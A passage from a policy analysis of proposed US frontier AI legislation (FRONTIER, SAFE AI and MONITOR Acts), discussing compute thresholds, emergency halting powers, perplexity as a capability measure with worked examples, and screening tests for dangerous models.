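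The sponsors wanted to protect small companies, which may explain why the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focused on only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If the thresholds stayed fixed, the bill would cover more companies each year as computing budgets and prices rose. Congress could have protected small companies by letting the Under Secretary only raise the revenue and spending thresholds, but raise or lower the compute threshold.

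The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or use inside the company if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. This emergency power covers developers in all three tiers, but only the verifiers that the largest companies hire are required to refer such a risk to the Secretary, and they have 72 hours to do so. The Secretary would probably learn of a dangerous model from a smaller company through an incident report, possibly after something had already gone wrong. The power does not cover models below 10^26 operations, including the distilled and biological models that critics of compute thresholds worry about.

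### The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI and MONITOR

By early December Trahan had produced a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released a draft of a rival bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, having published an outline on November 19. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced another rival, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff describes the bill's target as the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development.

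According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove.

| Bill | Who evaluates the models or developers | Main control on developers | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July text | Licensed independent verifiers, for the largest developers | Reports, safety frameworks and audits, with emergency orders | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
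| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards | Remain in force |
| SAFE AI, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with power to block release | Remain in force |
| MONITOR | Independent verifiers | Approval before release | Remain in force |

The announcement of the SAFE AI outline refers to "frontier" AI but gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold. The threshold would matter more under SAFE AI or MONITOR than under FRONTIER, because mistakes would have more serious consequences. If a harmless model were covered by mistake, FRONTIER would usually require its developer to file a report, while MONITOR would make the developer wait for permission to release it. Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties should come with a higher threshold therefore applies most strongly to MONITOR.

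SAFE AI's main constraint may be staff, as it is for the EU's AI Office. The government would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and each company would have evaluators on site. If staff are limited, either the threshold would have to cover only a few companies, or the evaluators would have to choose which of the models above it to test.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. Hashim called the delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would also make any compute figure in the law out of date before the duties began. Over 18 months, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold if it fell threefold a year, and more than thirtyfold if it fell tenfold a year.

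The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. Training compute is one such resource, and officials already know how to count it. To limit the growth of capabilities, they would first have to agree on a measure of general capability.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

OpenAI had just suggested such a measure. On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for standards that would keep people in control of the future. Under their proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), AI developers would agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability and revise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each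 limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. It is another way of expressing the loss in the scaling laws:

perplexity = e^L = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

L is the average loss, n is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Multiplying these together gives 0.01, so the perplexity is:

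(1 / 0.01)^(1/4) ≈ 3.2

On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 62.5%, 50%, 80% and 25%. Their product is 0.0625, which gives a perplexity of exactly 2, compared with 1 for a perfect predictor.

Perplexity has some of the practical advantages of training compute. It is a single number, measuring it requires no expert graders, and developers can forecast it from smaller training runs. Unlike compute, it also reflects better algorithms and data. On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the compute would lower a loss of 2 to about 1.78, and perplexity from 7.4 to 5.9. A perplexity threshold of 5.9 would also cover a competitor that used better methods to reach it with a tenth of the compute.

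Jared Kaplan, who led that study of scaling laws and is now at Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

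Perplexity can miss gains like Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump in hacking ability, which came from post-training alone. If officials had measured perplexity at the end of pre-training, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro would have had the same score. Perplexity also doesn't reflect the gains from longer reasoning. Kaplan warned that a developer approaching the limit could stop improving its pre-training and spend the money on reinforcement learning instead.

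Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a large change in one dangerous field. Suppose biology makes up 1% of the test text. If a model's loss on biology falls from 2 to 1 and its loss on everything else stays at 2, the average loss falls only to 1.99 and perplexity only from 7.39 to 7.32, although the model has become far better at predicting biology text.

A limit would be easy to game because a developer would want its model to look like a poor predictor. Training a model to hold conversations often makes it worse at predicting ordinary web text, even as it becomes more useful. Officials could avoid this by measuring before post-training, but then they would miss whatever post-training added. Results also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. If the four-token text in the example were divided into eight tokens and the model gave the whole text the same probability,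 its perplexity would be 100^(1/8), or about 1.8, instead of 3.2. Measuring the average per character would solve that problem. Developers would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

These objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only capability threshold, but weaker against using it alongside compute to notice models that became more capable through better pre-training. Anthropic's figures could help other developers check whether it works even for that purpose. Either use would still require tests of skills such as hacking to show whether a model is dangerous.

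### Testing a model to find out whether it must be tested

A rule that requires testing only for models with dangerous abilities is circular, because someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule covers it. Executive Order 14409 assigns this testing to the government, but the government sees only the unreleased models that developers choose to submit.

A rule can avoid this circularity for large models by starting with compute and using test results later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* describes a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, that would initially have placed systems trained with at least 10^24 operations in a "medium-concern" tier. Systems that had an ability that could pose major security risks, or that were at or very near the frontier, would have gone into a "high-concern" tier. Mowshowitz thought that 10^24 was too low. Under a two-step rule, a developer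 knows from the compute figure that it has to test a large model. The rule would miss a dangerous model below the compute threshold unless it gave officials another way to find it.

A cheap screening test could help find such models. In the earlier invented example, a compute threshold flagged 40 of 200 models and missed one dangerous model among the other 160. If an automated test cost $20,000 per model, screening those 160 would cost $3.2 million. If the test picked out the dangerous model and nine harmless ones, fully evaluating these ten would cost another $20 million. The $23.2 million total is much less than the $100 million expected loss from the model that the threshold missed, even at the lower of the two risks in the example.

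Screening every model is more realistic for hacking than for biology, where experts still have to judge the results. Even a cheap hacking test would be a burden if thousands of hobbyists had to run it. A regulator could instead test the most popular open-weight models itself after release.

Another option is to predict a model's dangerous capabilities from its general performance, as the May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have done. Developers could have applied that bill's performance clause without testing for dangerous capabilities. But general performance predicts particular dangers poorly, as the uneven gains of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

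A law can also apply only after a developer discovers that a model has a certain ability. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, lists evidence that a model can exploit software flaws on a dangerous scale, or that it can, without prompting, greatly speed up or automate AI research. The bill appears to make such discoveries reportable. This would help officials learn what companies have already found, but on its own it would reward companies that did not look. President Biden's 2023 order had the same weakness.

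Rules that cover companies by size or name leave each company to decide which of its models need full trials. The company can base that decision on cheap tests and its knowledge of how the models were trained. This works for companies with large safety teams, but it leaves out an unknown developer with one unusual model.

All of these screens have to measure what a model can really do. A developer that wants to avoid extra duties has a reason to use weak prompts or leave the model's refusals in place during testing. Officials could reduce this risk by repeating the screen on a sample of models with the refusals removed. To do this for a closed model, they would need the developer's cooperation, which Executive Order 14409 invites but cannot compel.
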